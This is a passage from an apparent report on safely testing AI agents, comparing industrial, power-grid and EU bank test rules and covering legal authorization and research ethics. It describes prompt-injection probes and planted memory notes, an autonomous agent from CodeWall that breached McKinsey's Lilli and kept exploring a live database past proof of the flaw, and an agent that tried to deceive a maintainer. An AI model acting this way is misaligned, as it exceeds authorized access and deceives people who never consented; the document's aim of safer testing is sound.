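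The guidance explicitly excludes securing production environments where agents operate. A retailer that wants to probe its live support agent can use most of the controls, but some don't transfer easily. For example, an operator can cut the network in a test environment at any moment, but doing so on the live system stops the service for every customer.

For live agents, Australia's ASD refers readers to the five countries' guidance. ASD (2026) also recommended in July that organizations isolate agents, monitor them continuously, test them regularly with attacks, and give them more autonomy only as confidence grows. Mascellino (2026), in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, reports that in August Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls.

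All of this is advice. The five countries' agencies "strongly recommend" their measures, in the Australian Signals Directorate's wording. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that the institute is not seeking to mandate requirements for developers, though it hopes good practice could later inform formal technical standards.

| Rule | Whom it covers | Force |
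|---|---|---|
| Australia's guidance on test environments | Organizations that test AI for hacking or cyber defense | Advice |
| The five countries' guidance on agents | Organizations that use agents | Advice |
| AISI's October changes | AISI's own evaluations | The institute's own policy |
| A developer's conditions for outside evaluators | Evaluators who work with that developer | Binding if the contract includes them |
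| GitHub's terms of service | Anyone who uses a GitHub account | Binding as a contract |

The last row applied in July, because GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions violated its terms. Hacking and privacy laws also apply to a test, whether or not the tester follows any guidance. The retailer can make the Australian advice binding on its tester by writing the controls into the rules of engagement, including the $1 limit, the permitted addresses and the name of the person who can stop the test.

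## How power, industry and finance test live systems

Power companies, factories and banks were testing their own systems by attacking them long before there were AI agents to test, and their rules differ. Engineers who run industrial equipment prefer to test a copy or wait until the equipment is out of service. EU law requires the largest banks to let testers attack systems that customers are using, without telling the staff who defend those systems. A company that wants to test a live agent can borrow from both approaches, but it helps to know why they differ.

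### Three accidents with industrial equipment

*Penetration Testing of Industrial Control Systems* (Duggan, 2005), a short report from Sandia National Laboratories in the US, describes three accidents. Two began with a ping sweep, which sends a brief message to every address on a network to see which machines respond. On an office network, this is one of the mildest tests.

During a sweep of a network that controlled nine-foot robotic arms, an arm whose controller was on standby became active and swung around 180 degrees. The person in the room happened to be out of its reach. At a chip factory, a sweep meant only to inventory the machines on the network froze the system that controlled production. This ruined $50,000 worth of wafers, the silicon discs that become chips.

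In the third accident, consultants hired to test a gas utility's office network carelessly strayed into a part that connected directly to the pipeline controls. The control system locked up, and the utility couldn't send gas through its pipelines for four hours.

Duggan gives no dates, places or company names for the three accidents. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), the US standards agency's main guide on the subject, repeats all three but cites Duggan, so it doesn't confirm them independently. Three accidents also can't show how often scans cause damage.

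Duggan's explanation of why they happen is convincing, though. Control computers stay in use much longer than office computers, so their processors are often generations behind and their networks are slow. An ordinary scan can overload them. Their software also does one narrow job, and a programming mistake may stay hidden for years until a scanner sends unusual input.

NIST's guide includes other cases that fit this explanation but involved no tester. In August 2006, the operator of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant had to shut down a reactor by hand after controllers stopped responding and two water pumps failed. Later tests showed that the controllers crashed when they received too much network traffic. At NASA, staff installed a security patch on equipment that controlled a large oven. The patch and restart stopped the oven's controls, and the resulting fire destroyed spacecraft hardware.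 The restart also interfered with the alarm, so nobody discovered the fire for three and a half hours.

The people who ran the ping sweeps thought they were only requesting information, and a person who tests an AI agent can easily make the same mistake. A short message is unlikely to crash an agent, but if the tester asks the support agent which orders it can cancel, the agent may try to find out by canceling one.

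### What control engineers do instead

Duggan suggests first asking whether a penetration test is necessary. The owner should work out which threats matter and whether the test is likely to find the flaws those threats could exploit. If the owner still needs the information, they can usually get it in a less intrusive way.

| What the tester wants to know | Usual method on an office network | Safer method on a control network |
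|---|---|---|
| Which machines are on the network | Send a message to every address | Read the network equipment's own records, trace the cables, or listen to existing traffic |
| Which services each machine offers | Scan the machine from outside | Check on the machine itself, or scan a duplicate |
| Which known flaws the services have | Run an automated vulnerability scan | Look up the software version in a public list of flaws, or scan a duplicate |

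The safer methods avoid putting test traffic on the working network, but they take longer and can miss things. According to NIST, listening to a network often takes days. It also doesn't detect machines that send nothing during that time, and it normally can't read encrypted traffic.

The retailer can use similar methods by reading its support agent's permissions and old logs before anyone sends a probe.

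When people do assess live equipment, Duggan insists that its operators know about the test and stand ready to deal with problems immediately. If the equipment has manual controls, someone who can use them must be present.

NIST's current guidance similarly recommends extreme caution with active scans, which send messages to the machines they examine, and scheduling them during planned outages whenever possible. For penetration tests, an organization can use a replicated, virtualized or simulated system. If it has to test the real equipment, it may need to take that equipment offline first. NIST also warns that a test on an office network must not spread to the control network, as one did at the gas utility.

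NIST allows live testing, but it tells organizations to analyze the risk first and then choose among the live system, an offline replica and a laboratory system. It wrote these recommendations for US federal agencies, and other organizations can follow them voluntarily.

NIST's general security rules require independent penetration testers for the most important systems, but the guide drops that requirement for industrial equipment. It still recommends independent testers, but notes that an organization may not find any with the right skills. This seems sensible, because an independent tester who doesn't understand the plant could be more dangerous than an employee who does. The retailer faces a similar choice if only the engineers who built its agent know what each of the agent's tools can do.

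### The power grid's choice between a copy and the live system

Companies that run the North American power grid have to follow binding security standards. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes them, and NERC's *CIP-010-5* covers changes to computer systems and the search for flaws in them. NERC classifies the systems by their impact on the grid. Requirement R3 of the standard sets this schedule:

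| When | What the company must do | Systems covered |
|---|---|---|
| At least every 15 months | A paper or active assessment | High and medium impact |
| At least every 36 months | An active assessment | High impact |
| Before a new system enters service | An active assessment, with exceptions for like-for-like replacements and exceptional circumstances | High impact |

A paper assessment relies on documents and settings, while an active one uses tools to examine the system itself.

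For the assessment every 36 months, the company can either use a test environment that "minimizes differences" with the live one or test the live system in a way that minimizes adverse effects. If it uses a test environment, it must document how the two differ in operation and what it did to account for the differences. As evidence, it might show an auditor a list of the differences with an explanation for each. It also has to write a plan for fixing any flaws, with a planned completion date.

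The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the US grid, approved eleven revised standards on March 19, 2026, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). They take effect in 2028, and until then an older version of CIP-010 offers much the same choice. The revisions are mainly meant to let power companies use virtual machines securely. Morgan Lewis' *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026), a law firm's guide to the changes, lists CIP-010 as one of the two standards that will change most in practice.

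The new version applies the three-year requirement "per system capability", so a company can claim an exception for equipment that can't support the assessment. FERC (2026) accepted that this exception comes with enough oversight and alternative protection. The exception is reasonable because some equipment is fragile, but it may leave the most fragile systems with the least testing.

The duty to document differences between the test copy and the live system would improve many tests of AI agents with very little extra work. Suppose the retailer's test report says that the copy refused to pay a refund in all 50 attempts. A reader can't tell how well that result applies to the live agent. A list of differences might add that the copy had no old customer notes, so an engineer searched the live agent's notes for instructions about refunds. The reader would then know which risk remained and what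 the retailer had done about it.

However, such a list can't make a copy more faithful, and it contains only the differences someone noticed. Without a camera on the real lamps, the smart-home researchers would not have learned that their simulator missed brief failures.

NIST's guide also describes an accident that supports testing on copies. In 1999, a gasoline pipeline failed in Bellingham, Washington, and the resulting fire killed three people. The control system performed poorly just before and during the accident, which made it harder for controllers to see what was happening and react. Federal investigators recommended an offline system for testing changes to the control database.

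### Why the EU makes banks test live

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) takes almost the opposite approach. Chapter IV requires selected financial companies to undergo threat-led penetration tests, which are supervised attacks that imitate a known real attacker. The companies must do this at least every three years, although a regulator can ask for tests more or less often. Under Article 26, each test must cover several or all of the company's critical or important functions and run on the live systems that support them.

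*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the detailed rules. They closely follow TIBER-EU, an older framework from the European Central Bank, which companies can still use where it is consistent with the new law.

The Commission gives two reasons for testing this way. An ordinary penetration test often examines one system in isolation, but a real attacker can exploit a company's people, procedures and technology together. Testing a copy of a bank's payment software, for example, doesn't show whether a clerk would believe a convincing phone call. The Commission also expects security staff who know about a test to be more alert than usual, which would change the result. The university network study had this weakness because the IT staff knew about the test.

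The Commission warns that a test can crash or damage systems, interrupt services, or cause data to be lost or disclosed. It therefore requires tests only of companies important enough to justify the risk, including the largest banks, many exchanges, and payment companies that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years. The authority in charge can excuse a company if an assessment shows that a test isn't justified.

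These are good reasons to think that live tests reveal something extra, but they don't show how much. The Commission refers several times to experience with TIBER-EU but gives no figures for the damage live tests have caused or for the flaws only those tests found.

Britain is outside the EU and has its own scheme for threat-led tests of financial companies, the Bank of England's CBEST.

### One bank test from start to finish

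Suppose a regulator tells a large bank to test its payment service.

1. The bank appoints a leader for the test, chooses a code name and sends the regulator a plan within three months. The leader then sets up a control team, which should be as small as possible. Apart from this team and the board, employees normally don't know about the test.
2. The control team writes the scope, and the bank has six months from the regulator's first notice to get it approved by the board and submit it. The team also assesses what the test could damage, both at the bank and elsewhere. This includes damage by the bank's own defenders, who might shut down a working service because they believe the attack is real. If the regulator finds the assessment inadequate, the team has to revise it.
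3. An outside firm studies who might attack this bank and how, which typically takes about four weeks. It proposes scenarios, and the leader selects at least three. At most one can involve a possible future threat instead of a known one.
4. The testers write an attack plan with specific goals, called flags. A flag might be access to a particular payment record. The control team and the regulator both have to approve the plan.
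5. The testers attack for at least 12 weeks and report on their progress at least once a week. If they get stuck, the control team can give them some help, such as a login, so that they can also test the later stages of an attack.
6. If an employee detects the attack, the control team finds out and stops the response from escalating where necessary. The leader can suspend the test if it threatens data, equipment or important services, including those of other companies. As a last resort, the test can continue with the testers and defenders working together, but only if the regulator agrees.
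7. Once the attack is over, the leader tells the defenders about it. The testers have four weeks to write their report. Within ten weeks of the end of the attack, the defenders write their own report and the two groups replay the attack together. They also explore things that the testers couldn't try earlier.
8. When the regulator has confirmed that the reports are complete, the bank has eight weeks to submit a summary and a plan for fixing the flaws. The plan has to explain the cause of each flaw and say who will fix it.

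If the preparation takes the full six months and the attack lasts the minimum 12 weeks, the process takes about 60 weeks, not counting the time to hire testers or wait for approvals.

### Who may attack a bank

The Commission requires an outside testing team to have a manager with at least five years of relevant experience and at least two other members with two years each. The testers must supply five references from earlier work and hold professional indemnity insurance that covers misconduct and negligence. According to *DORA*, an unofficial summary of the act, they must also be certified or follow a formal code of conduct, and someone independent must confirm that they manage risk properly.

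A bank that can't find a firm meeting all these conditions can hire one that falls short, if it takes steps to reduce the extra risk and records them. Some companies can use their own employees but must bring in outside testers for every third test. The most significant banks must always use outsiders, according to FMA's *DORA*, a guide from Austria's financial regulator. These rules are much stricter than NIST's approach to industrial equipment, probably in part because more firms have experience testing banks.

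Testers may not destroy equipment without authorization, make uncontrolled changes to data or systems, deliberately interrupt a critical function, or add systems to the scope on their own. Afterwards they must remove any hidden access and malicious software, securely delete stolen passwords, and tell the bank which accounts they compromised.

The cleanup rules also mention kill switches based on scope and date, which stop a tester's tools from working in the wrong place or after the test. The same idea would help with an agent that has lasting memory. If a tester plants a false note in the support agent's memory, ordinary software should delete it at the end of the afternoon. Writing an expiry date into the note would be much less reliable, because the model might ignore it.

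Insurance can repay the bank for lost money, but it can't make a customer's leaked records private again. Experience helps a tester avoid the leak. But five years of ordinary penetration testing may be less relevant to an AI agent, because the tester also has to understand how a model responds to text.

### What explains the difference

Physical danger is the most obvious difference between a factory and a bank, but it also matters whether effects can be reversed, how good the copies of the system are, what supervision there is, and whether it is known who owns the affected systems. To apply these factors to AI, suppose the retailer also sells food and uses a second agent to set the temperature in its cold store. The entries below are rough judgments.

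| | Industrial equipment | Large bank | Support agent | Cold-store agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical danger | Often high | Usually low | Low | Spoiled food can make people ill |
| Reversibility | Poor after physical damage | Often good for payments, poor for leaked data | Good for refunds, poor for emails | Poor once food has spoiled |
| Quality of copies | Good for a controller, worse for a whole plant | Good for software, poor for staff | Good for replies, poor for memory and customers | Good for commands, worse for the building |
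| Supervision | Operators who can take manual control | A control team and a regulator | An engineer who can switch it off | Staff at the store |
| Known owners | Usually | Mostly, including suppliers | Not for every mailbox it can reach | Usually |

Industrial owners have good reason to prefer testing a copy of a live system. A mistake on the live system can cause an injury that nobody can undo, and a spare controller of the same model may show the flaw just as well. A bank can accept more live testing because it can often correct a wrong payment and has a supervised procedure for stopping the test. However, industrial copies aren't always accurate, and a long interruption at a large bank could harm the whole financial system.

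The purpose of the test explains at least as much as these five factors. The industrial rules are mostly about finding flaws in machines, and operators have to know about the test because their job during it is to prevent an accident. The bank test also measures how employees respond to an attack, which it can't do if they expect one.

Some industrial companies have also wanted to know how their staff would respond. *Anatomy of a Red Team Attack*, in the trade magazine Automation World, describes a consulting business that carried out more than 60 security assessments of control systems over six years, ranging from standard assessments to full red-team attacks. In most cases, only a plant's top staff knew that it had ordered a red-team test. The account is evidence that secrecy depends on what a test is meant to find out, as well as on the industry. This secrecy seems hard to reconcile with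 Duggan's advice that operators must know about a test, unless someone who can take control of the equipment has been told.

### Which rules suit which agent

The support agent can't injure anyone directly, so the retailer doesn't need to wait for an outage or ban live tests altogether. But it can learn most of what it needs to know from tests on a copy, so it should run most of its tests there and record how the copy differs from the live system, as a power company would.

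For whatever remains, it can use smaller versions of several of the bank rules. It can assess the possible damage to other people beforehand, hire an experienced and insured tester, give one person the power to stop the test, and plan the cleanup. A 12-week attack would be excessive for an agent that can pay at most $200 at a time, and a test of the refund tool doesn't need to be secret.

Secrecy makes sense if the retailer wants to know whether its staff would notice a series of fraudulent refunds. A few people still have to know about the test, watch the log and be able to stop it. They should also prevent employees who believe the attack is real from hurting customers, for example by freezing every refund.

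The cold-store agent needs rules closer to NIST's. An engineer can first test it in shadow mode, so that a successful attack only adds a line to a log. If the retailer then needs to know how the real equipment reacts, it can wait until the store is empty and have someone stand by at the manual controls. The cooling equipment should also reject unsafe temperatures whatever the agent requests. An engineer can check that limit without attacking the agent.

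The gas accident shows why the connection between the two agents matters. If the support agent forwards complaints about warm deliveries to the cold-store agent, a probe sent to the support mailbox could change the actual temperature in the cold store. The retailer should trace which agents can send text to which others before anyone tests either one.

### Whether existing rules already cover agents

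Article 26 of DORA applies to live systems that support a bank's critical or important functions, so a test could presumably include an AI agent that helps to run one of those functions. The articles of the Commission's regulation don't mention AI agents, but their scope depends on what a system does for the bank, whatever technology it uses.

The regulation bars testers from making uncontrolled changes to a bank's information. This ban would be difficult to follow in a test of an agent, because the attacker often can't choose exactly what the agent changes, as the Gemini calendar study showed. A cautious tester would therefore keep the agent from changing real records, or give it access only to records made for the test.

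NIST has begun to revise its guide for industrial equipment. In January, its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) proposed new or expanded guidance on artificial intelligence and on digital twins, which are digital replicas of physical equipment. The call doesn't mention AI agents, but guidance on replicas could still help people who test agents like the one in the cold store, since a realistic replica would let them follow an attack through to its physical effect.

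### Where the comparison breaks down

The older rules assume that a system which passes a test will usually behave the same way tomorrow. That assumption is less safe for an agent, because its behavior varies from run to run. A report on an agent should therefore give the number of attempts and successes for each attack, whereas a report on a control system might just list the flaws. The variation also affects the replay at the end of a bank test. If the testers send the agent the same email again, it may act differently, and the defenders could study an attack that never happened. The defenders need a log of the model's inputs and outputs and the tool calls that ran.

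An agent's test results can also go out of date quickly. The AI company may well replace the model within the 36 months between a power company's active assessments, or even during the 60 weeks of a bank test. If the retailer tested only on fixed dates, it would then be relying on results for a model it no longer uses.

CIP-010 also requires power companies to test a change to a high-impact system before they make it, if it affects security controls, and to check for unauthorized changes at least every 35 days. The retailer can likewise test a new model before switching to it, if the AI company lets it stay on the old version for a while. If the model can change without notice, the retailer can run the same small set of harmless probes every week and order a fuller test when the results shift. This won't catch every change, because a model could answer those probes as before and still become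 easier to attack in some other way.

Like tests of AI agents, tests in these industries can put strangers at risk. The gas utility's customers lost their supply because of a test they knew nothing about, and the EU rules require banks to consider the effects on third parties. But it is easier to predict who could be affected by these tests than by tests of AI agents. An engineer can trace the cables that connect an office to a pipeline, and a bank knows its suppliers and can bring their employees into the control team. Nobody can list everyone an agent with an unrestricted email tool might reach.

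The bank's customers also have some outside protection because, although they don't individually agree to the test, a public authority reviews the risk assessment and can demand changes before the attack begins. If the retailer tests its agent on its own initiative, the only ones weighing the risk to its customers may be the retailer and the tester it pays.

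## Who can give permission for a test

A retailer can invite a tester to attack its support agent, but it can't give permission on behalf of the customer whose order the attack might expose or the email company whose servers carry the messages.

Authorization is permission given before a test by someone entitled to give it. A warehouse worker therefore can't authorize an attack on the payment program, and even the head of security can't authorize an attack after it has happened.

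A tester with good intentions still needs permission. A Dutch court fined Henk Krol even though it accepted that he had served the public interest. Permission also has to come before the test. If the retailer discovers an uninvited test, fixes the flaw and thanks the tester, it has decided not to complain, but it had no chance to set limits, warn its staff or back up its records first.

Organizations publish disclosure policies to tell outsiders how to report flaws. Some of these policies also give permission to test, while others give little more than an address to write to. In its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the US health department (HHS) promises researchers who make a good-faith effort to comply that "we will consider your research to be authorized". CERT/CC's template has a section where an organization can state which tests it authorizes, but the template also requires testers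 to obey all applicable laws. Testers have to read each policy to learn whether it permits testing, and if so, which systems they may test and by which methods.

### CodeWall's test of McKinsey's Lilli

On February 28, 2026, an AI agent run by the security startup CodeWall broke into Lilli, the internal AI platform of the consulting firm McKinsey. Consultants use Lilli to search the firm's research, analyze documents and discuss client work. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent started with only a domain name and worked without human supervision. Within two hours it could read and change the whole live database. The Stack reported that the agent's model use cost about $20.

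The agent got in through SQL injection, an old way of attacking databases, in a part of Lilli that required no login. CodeWall says the agent could reach 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts, among other data. The database also held Lilli's standing instructions, which a criminal could have edited to change the advice consultants received. CodeWall doesn't claim to have changed anything, and it says the test disrupted no live service.

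CodeWall reported the flaw on March 1. McKinsey replied the next day, closed the parts of Lilli that had needed no login, and asked for detailed evidence. CodeWall published its account on March 9. Two days later, McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) said that the firm had fixed the problem within hours and that an investigation supported by an outside forensics firm had found no evidence that "this researcher or any other unauthorized third party" accessed client data or confidential client information.

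**Did the disclosure policy authorize the test?** CodeWall says its agent suggested McKinsey as a target and cited the firm's public disclosure policy. But CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that he had prompted a model to look for high-profile organizations with such policies, so the choice was not fully independent. He says following McKinsey's policy "counts as explicit authorization to test within their guidelines".

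The HHS policy shows that a disclosure policy can be read this way. Whether McKinsey's should be read that way depends on its scope, and *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform*, by the security analyst Edward Kiledjian, points out that neither CodeWall nor independent reporters have confirmed that the policy covered Lilli's live systems. Read literally, McKinsey's phrase "any other unauthorized third party" implies that CodeWall was unauthorized too. Price also says that CodeWall requested safe harbor when it reported the flaw. That may have been ordinary caution, but a tester who needs an assurance should get it before the attack.

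Price adds that McKinsey's staff proofread and amended the article and agreed on the publication date. If so, McKinsey responded graciously to the test, but that isn't evidence that it had given permission. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1412* classes the test as an actual case of unauthorized access, but the entry relies on CodeWall's article and so adds little evidence.

By CodeWall's own account, its agent had live data, including a real employee's identifier, after 15 attempts. That proved the flaw, and CISA's template would have required the agent to stop there and report it. Instead, the agent explored the database and combined the first flaw with a second one to read individual employees' search histories. CodeWall nonetheless calls its testing "verification-only" and says it accessed the minimum necessary to confirm each flaw, determine its scope and impact, and document the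 evidence.

A tester can usually count records without opening them, and McKinsey could have counted its own. CodeWall would therefore have a weak defense if it replied that a company acts faster when it knows that 46.5 million messages are at stake.

It is unclear how much the agent read. Kiledjian complains that CodeWall doesn't separate the data its agent could have reached from the data it opened or copied, so the large totals may include data the agent never opened. According to SmarterX, a source close to McKinsey told the Financial Times that the agent saw only the names of the 728,000 files, and that McKinsey stored the files themselves elsewhere. CodeWall's totals and McKinsey's denial could therefore both be accurate. But the denial covers only client data, and the search histories belonged to employees.

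### Why one party's permission isn't enough

A signed agreement with McKinsey would have settled whether CodeWall could attack McKinsey's systems, but CodeWall still wouldn't have known whether a client minded a stranger reading a conversation about its finances. The retailer's support agent involves even more parties because it depends on programs that other companies run.

| Party | What it controls | What it can permit | What it can't permit |
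|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | The agent's instructions, the order database and the refund budget | Probes of its own agent and the loss of its own money | Attacks on its suppliers' systems |
| AI company | The model and the servers that run it | Attempts to make the model break its rules | Access to the retailer's orders |
| Email company | The mail servers | Unusual volumes or kinds of mail | Anything the agent does after reading the mail |
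| Payment company | The program that pays refunds | Test payments on its system | Refunds from the retailer's account |
| Customer | Their own account and mailbox | Probes that use their account | Access to another customer's order |

Suppose the tester sends 50 emails that each ask for a one-cent refund, and the retailer has agreed to lose 50 cents. The payment company may still mistake the burst of tiny refunds for fraud and freeze the retailer's account. The AI company may suspend the retailer for breaking its usage rules. Either action would stop refunds to real customers.

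The retailer needs a supplier's agreement only when a test would break that supplier's terms or put unusual strain on its systems. It can usually find out whether a test would do either by reading the contract and asking the supplier. A tester who sends one polite email with a nonsense word in it is using the email service normally, so that test doesn't need the email provider's agreement.

Testers who get permission from the wrong party can be arrested. In September 2019, Iowa's state court administration hired the security firm Coalfire to test courthouses. A sheriff arrested two Coalfire employees inside one courthouse at night, because the county owned the building and nobody had asked for its permission. Prosecutors eventually dropped the charges.

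### US hacking law

The main federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, bans people from accessing a computer without authorization and from exceeding the access they have. *Department of Justice Updates Criminal Enforcement Policy for CFAA Violations*, by the law firm Kaufman & Canoles, explains that the act carries criminal and civil penalties. The Supreme Court narrowed the act in 2021 in *Van Buren v. United States*, a case about a police officer who had looked up a license plate in exchange for money. The court held that he had not exceeded his access under the act because he was entitled to use the database, and his bad reason for using it didn't matter. By the same logic, having a good reason to test a database doesn't authorize someone who isn't entitled to use it.

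Good faith matters at a later stage, when a prosecutor decides whether to bring charges. The Department of Justice's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, a charging policy from May 2022, tells federal prosecutors to decline a case if the evidence shows good-faith security research. To qualify, a person must:

- access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw;
- work in a manner designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public; and
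- use the findings primarily to make that kind of system, or its users, safer.

When the Department of Justice announced the policy, it warned that calling something research is "not a free pass" for people acting in bad faith, such as those who look for flaws to extort the owner.

The Justice Department's charging policy for the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is an instruction to federal prosecutors about how to use their discretion, and it doesn't authorize anything. A defendant can't enforce it in court. State prosecutors have their own hacking laws and don't have to follow it. According to Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research*, the policy also has no effect on civil claims under the act, so a company can still sue a tester whom the government wouldn't prosecute.

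CodeWall could fairly claim good faith, since it reported the flaw the next day and there is no sign that it asked for money. Its article ends by inviting companies to become customers, and *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours*, from The Decoder, describes the hack as a calling card. But the definition allows commercial benefit as long as the main use of the findings is to improve security. The condition about avoiding harm is harder to meet, because CodeWall let an unsupervised agent explore a live database that it could change. McKinsey's later cooperation might well make prosecutors less interested in the case, but it would not count as authorization, because they look at whether someone had authorized the access at the time.

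**How the policy applies to an agent** is partly unsettled. Prosecutors will charge someone with exceeding their access only if code or configuration divides the computer into areas, and the person knowingly entered one that was closed to them. Breaking a website's terms of service is not enough. If the retailer's order database returns only the sender's own orders, code clearly closes off other customers' orders. If the only barrier is a sentence in the agent's standing instructions, lawyers could argue about whether it counts. The retailer wrote the sentence to configure the agent, but the model may not follow it. Still, a barrier doesn't have to work to show that an area is off limits.

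A careful tester wouldn't rely on winning that argument. As an example of a case prosecutors can bring, the policy describes a person who is allowed to use only their own account on a shared service but opens someone else's. Deliberately getting the support agent to reveal a stranger's order looks a lot like that.

### The Copyright Office's decision on AI research

A second federal law, Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, can apply because software is a copyrighted work. It bans circumventing the technical measures that control access to such works. The US Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions every three years.

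In the Copyright Office rulemaking that ended in 2024, Jonathan Weiss asked for an exemption from section 1201 of the DMCA for research into bias in generative AI, including the right to share methods (IPWatchdog, *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024). Shira Perlmutter, the office's head, recommended against it. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* quotes her as saying that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their own platforms rather than from section 1201. An exemption would not have helped, because an AI company can close a researcher's account even if copyright law allows the research.

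Part of the refusal helps testers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, whose Hacking Policy Council had lobbied for the clarification, reports that the office does not regard several common methods as circumvention, including prompt injection, prompts that get a model to break its rules, opening a new account after a ban, and getting around limits on how quickly a user can send requests. A tester who uses only these methods has a good argument against a legal threat under section 1201.

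Testers may still have a problem under the hacking law, which the decision didn't change. The Copyright Office doesn't consider opening a new account after a ban to be circumvention, but the Justice Department treats a person as unauthorized once they have received and understood an explicit written withdrawal of permission. If the ban was that explicit, the new account could be evidence that the tester knew they no longer had permission.

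Researchers who study bias or other harmful output have less protection than those who look for security flaws. The center notes that existing protections, and most companies' disclosure policies, may not cover work that isn't about security. The U.S. Copyright Office has begun a new round of exemptions. Its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) sets December 7, 2026 as the deadline for supporters' evidence, and the resulting exemptions will run from October 2027.

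### Britain and the EU

Under British law, whether a test is legal depends almost entirely on whether someone entitled to give permission did so. Under the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, access is unauthorized if the person is not entitled to control that access and has no consent from someone who is, and good intentions are not a defense.

The UK government promised in December 2025 to add a defense for researchers to its cybercrime law, but The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* reported in May 2026 that the plans were very narrow. According to people briefed on them, the defense would cover only the scanning of systems connected to the internet. Researchers would have to stop when they found a flaw, before confirming that it was real. They would also have to be British nationals, hold a particular accreditation that about 300 people have, and do the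 work personally. The plans didn't address testing by AI agents.

CodeWall's test would fail almost all of those conditions, but so would much more careful work. Even the tester who emails a nonsense word to the support agent is doing more than scanning. As of November 26, the government expected to bring forward the bill next year (Martin, 2026, *UK's long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again*).

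Ministers have reason to be cautious, because criminals could use a broad defense as legal cover. Lord Vallance, a minister, rejected earlier amendments in January 2025 because they could "inadvertently create a loophole", according to RUSI, a defense think tank. One proposal in evidence published by the UK Parliament would protect a tester who reasonably believed that the person in control would have consented. That would suit somebody in Price's position, but it would also reward testers for guessing what an owner would say when they could have asked.

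British researchers depend on prosecutors' discretion. The Record describes a researcher who entered a criminal's network during an investigation and later told a senior police officer. The officer said not to worry, because prosecutors would consider the public interest. An insurer is unlikely to accept that assurance as permission.

Some EU countries have gone further to protect researchers. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act encourages member states to do so, and *Now is the time to CyberUp*, by the security firm NCC Group, names Belgium, Portugal and Malta among those acting on it. Germany's justice ministry proposed a law to protect researchers in November 2024. NCC Group is campaigning for similar changes in Britain.

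Portugal's legal protection for security researchers took effect on April 3, 2026, as part of a decree described in ECIJA's *New Cybersecurity Legal Framework comes into force in Portugal* (2026). The protection recognizes that some useful testing happens without explicit authorization, according to HackerOne's *A Safer Future for Security Research*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Portugal Revises Cybercrime Law to Protect Security Researchers* lists strict conditions. Researchers may not seek economic advantage, violate data protection law, alter data or disrupt a service. They must report the flaw to the system's owner and the data protection regulator, and they must delete the data they collected within ten days of the fix.

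These conditions would probably exclude CodeWall, because it was looking for customers and its agent read employees' search histories. They can also be hard to apply to AI agents. The law rules out social engineering, which normally means tricking people, and it isn't obvious whether tricking an agent counts. The ban on altering data is clearer and would seem to exclude an uninvited probe that plants a note in an agent's memory or makes it issue a refund.

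A tester in Lisbon who probes an American retailer can't assume that Portuguese legal protection will prevent prosecution in the United States. An agent's tools may run in several countries, so one email could raise legal questions in each of them. Getting written permission from the owners is much simpler than working out which country's exception applies.

### Bystanders who never had the chance to agree

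A test can comply with all these laws and still use people who didn't agree to it. The Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012, adapts the ethics of research on human subjects to computing. It has four principles: respect for persons, beneficence, justice, and respect for law and the public interest.

Respect for persons normally requires informed consent. People have to know what the researchers will do, understand it and be free to refuse. The report extends this concern to people the research affects but doesn't target, which would include the retailer's other customers. A line about "security testing" in the retailer's terms of service wouldn't meet the standard, since hardly anyone reads the terms and a customer who objects can only shop elsewhere.

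Asking everyone for consent is often impossible. Under US rules for research on people, an ethics board can waive consent if the risk is minimal, the waiver doesn't harm people's rights or welfare, and the researchers couldn't practicably do the study without it. Where appropriate, the researchers tell people afterwards. A probe that might send one real customer a nonsense word could qualify, but reading a thousand strangers' orders would not, because the researchers could run the same test with two accounts of their own.

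A board outside the research team decides whether to permit a test. Companies that test their own products seldom have such a board, and as far as its article shows, CodeWall didn't have one either.

**The "hypocrite commits" study** shows that such a test can go badly wrong even when researchers take precautions. Linux is a free operating system whose maintainers review changes that anyone can propose. In 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota used false names to propose small changes that appeared to fix minor bugs but would have introduced security flaws, to see whether reviewers would notice. The researchers said that when a maintainer approved a change, they immediately explained the flaw, asked the maintainer not to use the change and supplied a correct one. They reported that none of their flawed code entered Linux.

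The university's ethics board decided that the study was not research on human subjects. This decision is hard to accept, because the researchers deceived people and measured how well they did their jobs. In April 2021, the maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman stopped accepting contributions from the university after someone else in the same research group sent in a batch of faulty changes. Developers then rechecked more than 400 of the university's earlier changes and found that most were fine. Wu and Lu apologized and withdrew their paper.

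The study was fairly careful by the standard of reversibility, but it took up the maintainers' time and damaged their trust, and its precautions did nothing to protect either. In the AI Security Institute's July incident, an agent tried to deceive a maintainer who also hadn't agreed to be part of a test. No researcher had planned this, but that made little difference to the maintainer.

Wu and Lu explained that they hadn't asked permission because maintainers who knew about the study would have been on the lookout. EU banks face the same problem, and their solution would have worked here too. The researchers could have asked a few senior people in the project, who could have approved the plan, set limits and kept it from the reviewers. The reviewers still wouldn't have consented individually, but someone responsible for the project could have refused on their behalf.

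### Whether testing in the public interest can wait

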